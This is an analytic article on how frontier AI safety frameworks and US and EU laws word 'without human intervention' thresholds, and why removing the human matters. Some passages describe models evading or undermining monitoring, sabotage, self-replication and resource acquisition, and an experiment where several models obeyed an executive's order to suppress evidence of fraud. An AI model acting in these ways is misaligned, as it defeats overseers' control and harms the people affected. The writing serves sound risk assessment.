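# Human Involvement as a Threshold in AI Risk Tiers

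## What AI risk tiers are and where the human comes in

An AI risk tier is a level in a scheme that sorts AI systems by how dangerous their abilities are. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier models, use tiers to decide what protections a model needs before release and, for the top tiers, before development continues. Several of the most severe tiers apply once a model can do something dangerous without human help, such as breaking into well-defended software or taking a biological agent from design to finished material. The thresholds for these tiers contain a human-absence clause, which requires the model to act without human intervention, direction or oversight. A common wording is "without human intervention".

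### Frameworks and thresholds

Most tiers come from frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that developers publish to state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted a policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. These policies began as voluntary promises, but some now have legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to define measurable risk tiers.

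Much of a framework consists of if-then commitments. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. The "if" half is normally a capability threshold, which is a described ability that puts a model in a higher risk tier and triggers safeguards once the model has it.

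A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, stated as the likelihood and severity that a regulator or company will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, take examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI equivalent might be that the chance of criminals using a system to cause a given sum of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

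Nobody can yet estimate that last figure reliably. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that aviation regulators have long records of failures to work from, while frontier AI has little history and may fail in unprecedented ways. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model the pathways to harm to find the capability at which risk would pass that limit. The company writes that capability into its framework and relies mainly on it when making decisions. However, Bengio and colleagues observe that frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative threshold for acceptable risk, so a reader who doubts that a capability belongs in a given tier usually has no stated number to check it against.

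OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm" from biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model is High if it significantly amplifies existing routes to such harm, for instance by letting more people carry out a known kind of attack. It is Critical if it opens a qualitatively new route with no ready precedent. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while a Critical model needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The company's guideline is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

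OpenAI describes its formal decision on whether a model has reached a threshold as a holistic judgment on all the available evidence, and no test score triggers it automatically. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance, and staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can accept the result, ask for slower and deeper studies such as expert attacks on the system or laboratory work, or find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards. Company leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation.

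### Helping a person or acting alone

A dangerous model can be described in two ways, by the dangerous things it could help a person do (uplift) and by those it could do alone (autonomy). OpenAI's capability thresholds cover both.

Uplift is how much better a person can do a task with the model than without it. For example, two similar groups of beginners might attempt the same laboratory task, one with the model and one with only a web browser. If 35 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second succeed, the uplift is 15 percentage points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the change in a person's ability to carry out malicious tasks, relative to existing public tools. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on this kind of uplift, since it concerns the help a model gives to novices.

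Autonomy is what the model does by itself. The natural test is an unaided run, in which people set the goal and the environment and then are not allowed to help. A model could reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology either by helping an expert create a dangerous new agent or by completing the work on its own with laboratory equipment.

A model that acts alone in this sense may still have a person behind it. A criminal could choose the victim and start the model, then take no further part. The model could also depart from what its developer intended and do harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI plans separate safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models, and an autonomous capability can matter for both.

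An uplift study compares people working with the model to people working without it. An unaided run shows only whether the model succeeded, not whether people could already have done the same thing without it. To find that out, an assessor must estimate marginal risk, which is the expected harm a model adds beyond what people could already cause with other available tools.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten groups a year attempt a certain attack, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and a successful attack causes $1 billion in damage. Expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises each group's chance to 3 per cent, expected harm rises to $300 million a year, so the model's marginal risk is $200 million a year. The uplift is two percentage points, but the marginal risk also depends on how many groups try and how much damage a success does, so a large uplift on a task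 that hardly anyone attempts may add little expected harm.

Everything turns on the baseline. If a rival's model had already raised each group's chance to 2.5 per cent, the new model would add only $50 million, although total expected harm would still be $300 million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" pattern, in which each model looks like a small addition while the total climbs unnoticed, and notes that developers choose differing baselines. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids the drift by comparing against the tools of 2021. The price is that the comparison also credits a new model with help that people can by now get elsewhere. (OpenAI itself uses "marginal risk" more narrowly, for its rule on when it may relax safeguards because another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without them.)

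*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure that starts with the risk when nobody uses a language model, estimated from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then works out how much risk the models add. It makes an exception for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, because that risk has no baseline without AI. A cyberattack that a model carries out on a criminal's orders does have a baseline, because there are records of attacks by humans. An assessor should therefore determine which of these dangers a clause addresses before estimating how much risk the model adds.

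### What testers mean by full ability and strong defences

Elicitation is the effort spent on prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's full ability in a test. A model that fails a hacking exercise on its only attempt may pass, unchanged, when testers let it run code, read the error messages and try again. OpenAI approximates what a capable attacker could get from a model by testing a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It still regards the result of any single round as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because someone may find a better method later.

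That supporting software is the harness, which Bengio and colleagues call scaffolding. It gives a model tools, memory and the ability to act in a loop. A simple harness passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and repeats until the task is finished. Without a harness, a language model only produces text, so any finding that "the model" acted alone is about the model and its harness together. People write the harness before the run begins, which is one reason "without human intervention" is hard to define precisely.

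Cybersecurity thresholds also use the terms "zero-day" and "hardened target". A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about and for which no fix exists yet, such as a mistake in a web browser that lets a malicious page run commands on a visitor's computer. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of a flaw. A hardened target is a system with strong, current defences, such as an up-to-date browser that confines each page to a sealed compartment, so that an attacker who compromises the page still has to break out of the compartment. An old router with its factory password is not hardened. Most real systems fall between these two examples. OpenAI's thresholds mention "reasonably hardened" targets at High and "hardened" ones at Critical, but they don't define how strong the defences must be.

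### Three questions that became practical in 2026

Anyone who relies on a human-absence clause needs to know whether human absence can be measured, whether the clause can be gamed, and whether it tracks the harm an AI system adds. A tester can log every message that reaches a model during a run, but must still decide whether restarting a crashed server counts as intervention. Koessler and colleagues warn that numerical risk limits give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. A human-absence clause may be easier to get around, because a company could keep a person in the process who has no real influence on the outcome and call the model assisted. The clause may also track added harm poorly, since a model that needs a person to press a key once an hour could be almost as dangerous as one that needs nobody, and a model that works entirely alone may achieve nothing that people with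 ordinary tools could not.

These questions mattered less in practice while no model came near the top tier. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no model with Critical capability and expected to update its framework before it did. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. Later that month, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold, the first the company had placed at that level. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

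One of the two alternative conditions for that tier contains the words "without human intervention". In its plain-language summary, OpenAI wrote instead that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step". This is a looser condition, because a model could meet it even if a person stepped in occasionally. The stricter phrase also appears in the top cyber and biology tiers of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its obligations under Californian and European rules, so regulators also have reason to ask what it means.

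A person who must judge whether a model meets such a clause can take the work in this order:

1. Read the clause word for word. Note whether it excludes intervention, direction or oversight, and whether an "or" gives the model another way into the tier.
2. State why the human matters, that is, what danger grows when the person is no longer needed.
3. Decide which human acts count as involvement, and do so before seeing any results.
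4. Run the tests, or inspect someone else's, in cybersecurity, biology, and AI research and other long tasks.
5. Check whether the developer, the testers or the model itself could have tilted the result.
6. Compare the result with the marginal risk, against a stated baseline.
7. Write the determination, with the counting rule and the evidence set out fully enough for someone else to dispute it.

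## How frameworks and laws word the requirement

A human-absence clause may exclude a person in any of three roles. An expert supplies knowledge or skill that the task needs. An operator steers the model, for instance by choosing the next target or correcting a failed attempt. An overseer watches the model and can stop it. One person may fill all three roles, but a clause that excludes the operator can still allow an overseer. Many thresholds that appear to be about autonomy exclude nobody, because they concern a model that helps a person.

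Developers revise these texts often, so readers need to check that they have the right version. OpenAI judged Astra under its Preparedness Framework. Version 2 of that framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026. The latest, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April. It sets Critical Capability Levels for severe risks and Tracked Capability Levels for lesser ones, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, still uses both. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version.

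The table gives the key words of each threshold and shows which human is absent, from which steps, whether people may still supply tools and setup, and whether a model can reach the same tier another way. OpenAI often joins alternative conditions with a capitalised "OR". The labels in brackets distinguish those conditions and don't appear in the frameworks.

| Threshold | Key words | Human absent | Steps covered | Tools and setup | Other way into the tier |
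|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | None; the model helps a novice | None | Not stated | None |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical (expert condition) | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | None; the model helps an expert | None | Not stated | Laboratory condition |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical (laboratory condition) | "full engineering and/or synthesis cycle"; "without human intervention" | Expert and operator | Engineering, synthesis or both | Allowed: "connected to tools and equipment" | Expert condition |
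| OpenAI, cyber, High (operations) | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | Operator, by implication | The whole operation | Not stated | Automated work on vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, cyber, High (vulnerabilities) | "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Operator, by implication | Finding and exploiting flaws | Not stated | Automated operations |
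| OpenAI, cyber, Critical (exploit condition) | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels"; "without human intervention" | Expert and operator | Finding flaws and building exploits | Tools allowed: "tool-augmented" | Campaign condition |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical (campaign condition) | "given only a high level desired goal" | Expert and operator, once someone has set the goal | Planning and carrying out the attack | Not stated | Exploit condition |
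| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | None; the model helps researchers | None | Not stated | None |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical (agent condition) | "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | Researchers, by implication | AI research | Not stated | Speed condition |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical (speed condition) | "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" | None required | None | Not stated | Agent condition |
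| OpenAI, Long-range Autonomy | "without being directed by a human" | Operator | A long sequence of actions that realises a High threat | Not stated | Not a tier |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | None; the model helps people with basic training | None | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | A world-leading specialist; a skilled team remains | Work that needs the specialist | A well-resourced team supplies them | None |
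| Anthropic, misaligned systems | "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" | Effective overseer, by implication | Sabotage | Assumes "extensive access to sensitive assets" | None |
| Anthropic, automated research (substitution) | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | All those researchers | All their work | Not stated; cost within a factor of five | Acceleration |
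| Anthropic, automated research (acceleration) | "double the rate of progress" | None required | None | Not stated | Substitution |
| Google DeepMind, weapons and cyber | "uplift" | None; the model helps an attacker | None | Not stated | None |
| Google DeepMind, stealth (tracked level) | "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms" | Effective overseer | Whatever the model conceals | Not stated | None |
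| Google DeepMind, research acceleration | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | None required | None | Not stated | Automation is a separate level |
| Google DeepMind, research automation | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" | The team | All its work | Not stated; cost roughly comparable | Acceleration is a separate level |
| Meta, High and Critical | "substantially contribute to any threat scenario" | None required | None | Counts tools available in the planned deployment | Critical has a second route, where the model "uniquely" enables a scenario |
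| Meta, example capabilities for scams | "with minimal human intervention" | Operator, for the most part | Moving money and running accounts | Not stated | Examples, not conditions |

### How far the tiers depend on removing the human

A model can reach Critical, the top level of OpenAI's scale, while people are still involved. The three tracked categories contain ten conditions, and two of them, both at Critical, include the phrase "without human intervention." Those two are in cybersecurity and biology, and each has an alternative that also qualifies a model as Critical. The cybersecurity alternative allows a person to supply only a goal, while the biology alternative has an expert working throughout. In self-improvement, a model that a research team uses every day could reach Critical on speed alone.

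Anthropic's two weapons thresholds depend on whom the model helps or replaces. The threshold for non-novel weapons concerns people with something like an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, Anthropic imagines a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities. A model meets the threshold if it lets that team do what, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The model would still qualify if the team steered it at every step. Failure in an unaided run is therefore weak evidence that a model falls below this threshold, because the team might provide the missing help.

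Google DeepMind uses uplift for both weapons and cyberattacks, and measures it against a world without generative AI. Its cyber level depends on how much extra harm attackers could do with a model, so a model that needs constant guidance could matter as much as one that breaks into systems alone. Meta likewise asks how far a model contributes to specified threat scenarios. In one scenario, flaws in popular software that expert teams would need a month or more to find are found and exploited automatically, at much lower cost or in much less time than is feasible without frontier AI. Autonomy appears mostly among the example capabilities that might enable such a scenario, and a model without those capabilities could still reach Meta's High tier by contributing in another way.

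Research automation thresholds come closest to a common pattern of replacing people, but the developers differ on which people. Anthropic's substitution test covers all of its research scientists and engineers. DeepMind's covers "any team" of Google researchers working to improve AI capabilities. "Any" could mean whichever team one picks, including the hardest to automate, or it could mean at least one team, and a small specialised team would be much easier to automate. The first reading fits DeepMind's rationale better, because DeepMind warns that someone with such a model and enough computing power could reach far more powerful capabilities in a short time.

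All three developers also have a threshold based on the pace of progress, which can be met while people are still involved. Anthropic's is met when it observes or expects the pace to double, provided that automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for much of the doubling. At double the pace, two years' progress happens in one. If effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, from more computing power and better algorithms, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Researchers might still direct all of that work. DeepMind expects acceleration to come more from models built into workflows than from a model alone.

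### Reading OpenAI's conditions closely

The exploit condition in the Critical cyber tier covers finding zero-days and turning them into working exploits, so a model could meet it without attacking anyone. "Tool-augmented" means people can provide tools, but OpenAI doesn't define which tools or how much preparation is allowed. A harness that only runs the model's code is clearly acceptable. It is unclear whether the harness could also include an expert's list of the parts of a program most likely to contain flaws, since the run would then use human judgement from the start, even if nobody intervened after it began.

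Besides restricting human involvement, the exploit condition requires that the exploits span all severity levels and work in many hardened, critical, real-world systems. A single exploit made without human help would not be enough, however sophisticated it was. An assessor who checks only for human involvement therefore leaves part of the condition untested. OpenAI's one-sentence summary of the Astra decision keeps "many" but leaves out the severity levels.

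The campaign condition restricts what a person tells the model. "Get into this company's payroll system" is a high-level goal, while a list of the company's servers with a suggested method for each goes well beyond one. The word "only" implies that the person gives no further guidance. The condition leaves largely open whether the person may do things that give no guidance, such as restarting a crashed machine. A run with one such restart could satisfy the campaign condition but, on a strict reading, fail the exploit condition.

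OpenAI's two Critical conditions for biology require different kinds of threat. Helping an expert counts only if the result is a highly dangerous novel threat. Under the laboratory condition, a "regulated or novel" threat is enough, so a model can be Critical for making a known agent by itself but not for helping an expert make the same agent.

The laboratory condition, which requires the full "engineering and/or synthesis cycle", is also unclear about whether a model that makes an agent from a published design has completed enough of the work. OpenAI repeats the condition in Tier 3 of its Frontier Governance Framework and illustrates it with a model that carries out a full "design-acquisition-production-deployment pipeline". Acquiring materials and deploying the weapon go beyond engineering and synthesis, so an assessor who treated the illustration as the test could exclude a model from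 the tier even though it met the condition.

The High cyber level is better read as including a large boost to human attackers, if that boost removes a real bottleneck. OpenAI describes a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations "including by" automating them, and "including" normally introduces examples. The corresponding tier in the Frontier Governance Framework supports this reading more clearly, because OpenAI adds there that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, objects that AI might massively strengthen human attackers before it automates their work, and that a threshold requiring automation would miss this. The objection applies if High requires automation. An assessor who takes that narrower reading should say so, since it could decide the case.

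Long-range Autonomy has the loosest wording. It covers a model that carries out a long series of harmful actions "without being directed by a human", and OpenAI includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information. People may therefore take part in the attack as victims, as long as nobody directs it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the original order counts as direction. If it does, only attacks that the model starts on its own initiative qualify. By contrast, the neighbouring research category, Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, covers models that survive, copy themselves and acquire resources, whether they follow explicit instructions or act on their own initiative.

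### How the wording changed

The first version of OpenAI's framework, a beta published on 18 December 2023, had a category called Model Autonomy (OpenAI, 2023). The 2025 version split it into three: AI Self-improvement, Long-range Autonomy, and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. Only self-improvement became a tracked category with High and Critical tiers. OpenAI argued that a hard-to-follow acceleration in AI capabilities was a distinct and possibly irreversible risk that needed its own tests, and that the threat models for the other two categories were not yet mature.

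Since the split, a model's ability to work alone for a long time has not by itself put it in a tier of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But if a model has Long-range Autonomy and also High or Critical capability in a tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment. An "autonomy" result in an older OpenAI assessment can't be matched to a current category without checking which of the three abilities the tests measured.

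OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers general autonomy again. Its top tier for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works autonomously for extended periods, and can evade human control in ways that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out. A model that worked autonomously under effective monitoring would not fit this description. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks tied to self-improvement.

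DeepMind moved in a similar direction, from a risk domain about models acting alone to a test of whether a model can get around the people monitoring it. Version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2024) listed Autonomy as a risk domain, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. By version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025), the framework had replaced this domain with two illustrative levels of "instrumental reasoning". At Level 1, a model understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that DeepMind cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without further protections. At Level 2, this remains true even when people or software monitor the model's relevant outputs. Version 3.1 turned Level 1, almost word for word, into the tracked level for stealth, with periodic risk assessments, and has no separate Level 2.

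Anthropic has changed whose work a model must be able to replace to cross its threshold. The company's early autonomy tests used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025, according to the change log from Anthropic (2026), version 2.1 of its policy created separate thresholds for fully automating entry-level AI research and for dramatically accelerating progress. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. It rewrote the whole policy two weeks later. Under version 3.4, the model must be able to substitute for the entire research staff, a much higher bar than replacing one junior researcher. A statement that a model "has not automated research" can therefore mean something quite different in late 2026 than it did in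 2025.

Smaller edits can matter too. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy clarified that doubling refers to the rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity may not double progress, because computing power and other inputs also limit the pace of research. In May 2026, version 3.3 revised the novel weapons threshold, so an assessment from that spring may have used the old one.

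### Absence of help and absence of oversight

California's Senate Bill 53 refers to a lack of human oversight in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers incidents in which a frontier model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In one kind of incident, a model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and its conduct is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. The other two kinds are a model giving expert-level assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model evading the control of its developer or user. Neither of these requires a lack of human oversight, so a risk can qualify without it, as in OpenAI's framework.

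Capability thresholds and the Californian definition both use wording like "without human intervention", but the meaning differs. In a capability threshold, the clause rules out human help, because a success doesn't show what the model can do alone if a person corrected its mistakes during the test. In the Californian definition, the clause also rules out human oversight, and it describes the circumstances in which a model causes harm.

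California's clause covers a model's conduct only when all three forms of meaningful human involvement are missing. Suppose that a developer tests a model on a copy of a company network. Five engineers read every command as the model issues it, and any of them can stop the run, but they never step in, and the model breaks in. The run is good evidence that the model can do this without help, but the continuous oversight puts its conduct during the test outside the clause. Now suppose that a criminal gang feeds the same model passwords and advice all day without caring what else it does. The model has plenty of help and hardly any meaningful oversight, but the gang's constant intervention would probably keep this attack outside the clause too.

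The word "meaningful" has the opposite effect. A person who is formally part of the process but has no real influence on its outcome would not obviously take conduct outside the Californian definition. OpenAI's clauses have no such qualifier, so on a literal reading even a trivial intervention defeats "without human intervention". Applying the statute means judging the quality of someone's involvement, while the framework leaves the assessor to decide which acts count as intervention at all.

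OpenAI's compliance document shortens the Californian language. It defines loss of control to include "autonomous conduct" that would be one of the same four crimes if a human committed it. "Autonomous" is easier to read but drops the distinction between oversight, intervention and supervision, so someone checking the company's compliance should consult the statute for those terms.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a shorter phrase, "no meaningful human intervention". Under that wording, a silent observer would not count as intervening, but in California the observer might count as oversight. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The definition may have changed, so anyone applying the act needs the amended text.

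The European Union's Code of Practice instead treats loss of control as a risk that people will lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. This includes cases where a person tries to intervene and fails. If nobody intervened during a test, its log cannot be used to determine whether an intervention would have worked.

The code leaves each developer to define its own risk tiers, so a company's own wording can end up in a regulatory document. Both of OpenAI's "without human intervention" conditions now appear in one. OpenAI sets a much lower bar for harm in that document than in its Preparedness Framework, including risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but it kept the clause unchanged and still did not define "intervention."

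## Why the tiers turn on removing the human

An assessor can only test for the missing person's contribution if someone has stated what it was supposed to be. Suppose an engineer restarts a crashed server and the model then finishes the attack. If the danger is that more people will have the skill to attack, the restart hardly matters, because it took almost no skill. But it matters a good deal if the danger is that nobody is left who might refuse to continue, because the engineer could have refused.

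Human involvement can matter for five reasons. People supply scarce skill. They supply labour, and their working hours limit how many operations they can run. They work slowly, which gives defenders time. They are a source of restraint, because they can refuse, fear punishment, get caught or inform on each other. They also oversee the AI system itself.

OpenAI states an "associated risk" beside each threshold in its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind also explain many of their thresholds. The table matches these explanations to the five reasons. The matching is an interpretation, because no developer uses these labels.

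| Threshold | Stated concern | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | "Significantly increased likelihood and frequency of biological or chemical terror events" | Skill |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | "Proliferating the ability to create a novel threat vector" | Skill |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | "significantly automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks"; models that bypass monitoring | Labour and oversight |
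| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | "catastrophe from unilateral actors"; novel operations that are "unpredictable and scarce" | Skill and, by implication, restraint |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | New risks arising so fast that "our current oversight practices are insufficient" | Speed and oversight |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Expertise is "currently the primary barrier" | Skill |
| Anthropic, misaligned systems | Sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Oversight |
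| Anthropic, automated research | Other threats could "develop very quickly" | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, research automation | Much more powerful capabilities "in a short amount of time" | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, stealth | A model "significantly undermining human control" | Oversight |

### Skill and labour

The skill argument assumes that more people want to cause mass harm than know how. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind argued that non-experts can't carry out many biological attacks because they don't know which agents could do great harm or how to acquire and misuse them. A model that supplies that knowledge increases the number of capable attackers, even if an amateur carries out every physical step. This is why most thresholds based on skill don't require the AI to act without a human.

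When a skill threshold excludes people, the purpose is to keep their skill from affecting the result. Under OpenAI's exploit condition, an expert's hint about where to look would therefore invalidate a run, but help that requires no expertise would not.

OpenAI's laboratory condition for biology is harder to explain. The associated risk is that more people could create a new agent that is highly lethal and spreads easily, which could cause millions of deaths. This risk explains the alternative condition, about helping an expert, but OpenAI doesn't separately explain why a laboratory that needs no people is worse than one with a technician. An assessor has to supply the reason, which could be the technician's practical skill or their chance to notice what is going on and object.

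Labour matters for attacks that take many hours but no rare skill. DeepMind's 2024 framework had separate cyber levels for skill and labour. "Cyber enablement" meant helping amateurs carry out sophisticated attacks, and "cyber autonomy" meant fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. DeepMind noted that people with limited expertise could already carry out these opportunistic attacks, but that automation would make them much cheaper and possible at scale. In a post on its cyber tests, Google DeepMind (2025) again linked lower costs for attackers to larger-scale attacks. The 2026 framework has a single cyber level based on added harm, so DeepMind no longer has to decide whether a model has removed the need for skill or for labour.

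The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes most developers' cyber thresholds as variations on two ideas: a model that significantly helps non-experts, and a system that attacks without human intervention. The Forum argues that human-assisted attacks are "limited by operator expertise and availability", while autonomous systems could run continuously against many targets at once. A model can remove one of these limits without the other. For example, a model that finds brilliant exploits but needs a restart every ten minutes mainly removes the limit on expertise, while one that sends ordinary phishing emails all night mainly removes the limit on availability.

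### The labour argument in numbers

Suppose an operation takes 100 hours of work. A person must supply a share *h* of that work, and the model does the rest. Someone with 100 hours available can then run at most 1/*h* operations, which is 5 if the share is 20%, 10 if it is 10%, and 100 if it is 1%.

The maximum number of operations rises fastest as the person's share of the work nears zero. Cutting that share from 100% to 2% raises the maximum from 1 to 50, and cutting it from 2% to 1% adds another 50. Labour stops being a limit only when the share reaches zero, which is the best argument for drawing a line there.

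The formula gives a maximum because it assumes that the person loses no time switching between operations and that no two operations need attention at the same moment. It also describes only one person, whereas a group of *n* people can run *n*/*h* operations. This means 20 people who each do 20% of the work in their operations can match one person who does 1%. A large organisation can therefore run more operations by hiring more people, so removing the last human task matters most for small groups. The Frontier Model Forum notes that frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced attackers might use AI, although they may be able to do the most harm.

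Other limits may constrain the attacker long before the human share reaches zero. The next table uses invented figures to show the effect of two of them. In the third column, only 40 suitable targets exist. In the fourth, the attacker has $100,000, can hire people at $100 an hour, and must spend another $500 on computing for each operation that uses the model.

| Human share of the work | Maximum for one person with 100 hours | Same person, 40 targets | Attacker with $100,000 |
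|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 20% | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 66 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 166 |
| 0% | No limit | 40 | 200 |

The apparent jump in operations when the human share of the work reaches zero disappears if either targets or money are limited. With 40 targets, the number of operations stops rising once the human share falls below 2.5%. With a fixed budget, removing the last 1% of human work allows only a fifth more operations, because computing has become the main cost.

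Physical materials can be an even harder limit. OpenAI points out that a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, and a model that saves labour doesn't supply either. Defenders also respond, and if they fix a flaw after its tenth use, an attacker who could have used it a thousand times gets only ten. Google DeepMind cites automated defence and social adaptation as reasons its cyber level probably doesn't justify stricter protection against model theft.

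The model itself could remove some of these limits. DeepMind's 2024 framework described a model that acquires resources on its own and uses them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. A shortage of money or computing power would not limit such a model for long. An assessor who argues that the jump at zero human involvement isn't real should therefore identify the limit that prevents it and show that the model can't remove that limit.

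### Speed, restraint and oversight

A person's share of the work in an attack is a poor guide to how much they slow it down. Imagine an attack with one hour of machine work and ten points at which someone must approve the next step. If each approval takes half an hour, the attack lasts six hours. If someone at the keyboard approves each step within ten seconds, it lasts less than 62 minutes, close to the hour it would take with nobody involved. The Frontier Model Forum fears that the speed and scale of autonomous attacks could overwhelm human defenders. To test the concern about speed, an assessor should measure waiting time and compare it with the time defenders need, because the number of interventions alone doesn't show how long an attack takes.

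The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists rapid self-improvement among the threats from autonomous behaviour because it could outpace governance and leave less time to address other risks. This concern is about speed, so, like the thresholds based on the pace of progress, it applies even if human researchers are still involved.

No developer in the first table explicitly mentions restraint. OpenAI comes closest with "unilateral actors", which suggests people who can cause a catastrophe without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic addresses a similar danger in its recommendations for companies whose models can automate research. It expects these companies to need internal controls that even the chief executive can't easily get around.

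Restraint matters because each accomplice a plot needs has a chance to stop it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often expect subordinates to question or even override illegal or unethical orders, such as commands to harm civilians. If a plot needs 20 accomplices and each has an independent 5% chance of informing the police, the chance that at least one does so is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), compared with 5% for a single accomplice. Most of this protection is lost before the last accomplice is removed, whereas the largest gains in labour come when the last human is removed. A threshold at zero human involvement therefore fits the labour argument better than the restraint argument.

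A model might show restraint of its own. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) contrasts agents designed to obey the law with "AI henchmen", which break it whenever that serves the person they work for. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chief executive instructs an AI agent to suppress evidence of fraud and violence, with ten runs per model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 complied every time, while Google's Gemini 2.5 complied eight times and Gemini 3 Pro nine. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 always refused. One scenario can't establish general rates, but the results differed even between OpenAI's own models, so an assessor can't assume that a model will comply or that it will refuse.

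Refusal rates have since improved. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But a user can rephrase a refused request and try again, at least until monitoring catches the attempt, while a criminal who approaches the wrong accomplice may have created a witness. Tests of what a model can do without human help usually can't show how often it would refuse, because OpenAI and others test capability with versions that rarely refuse.

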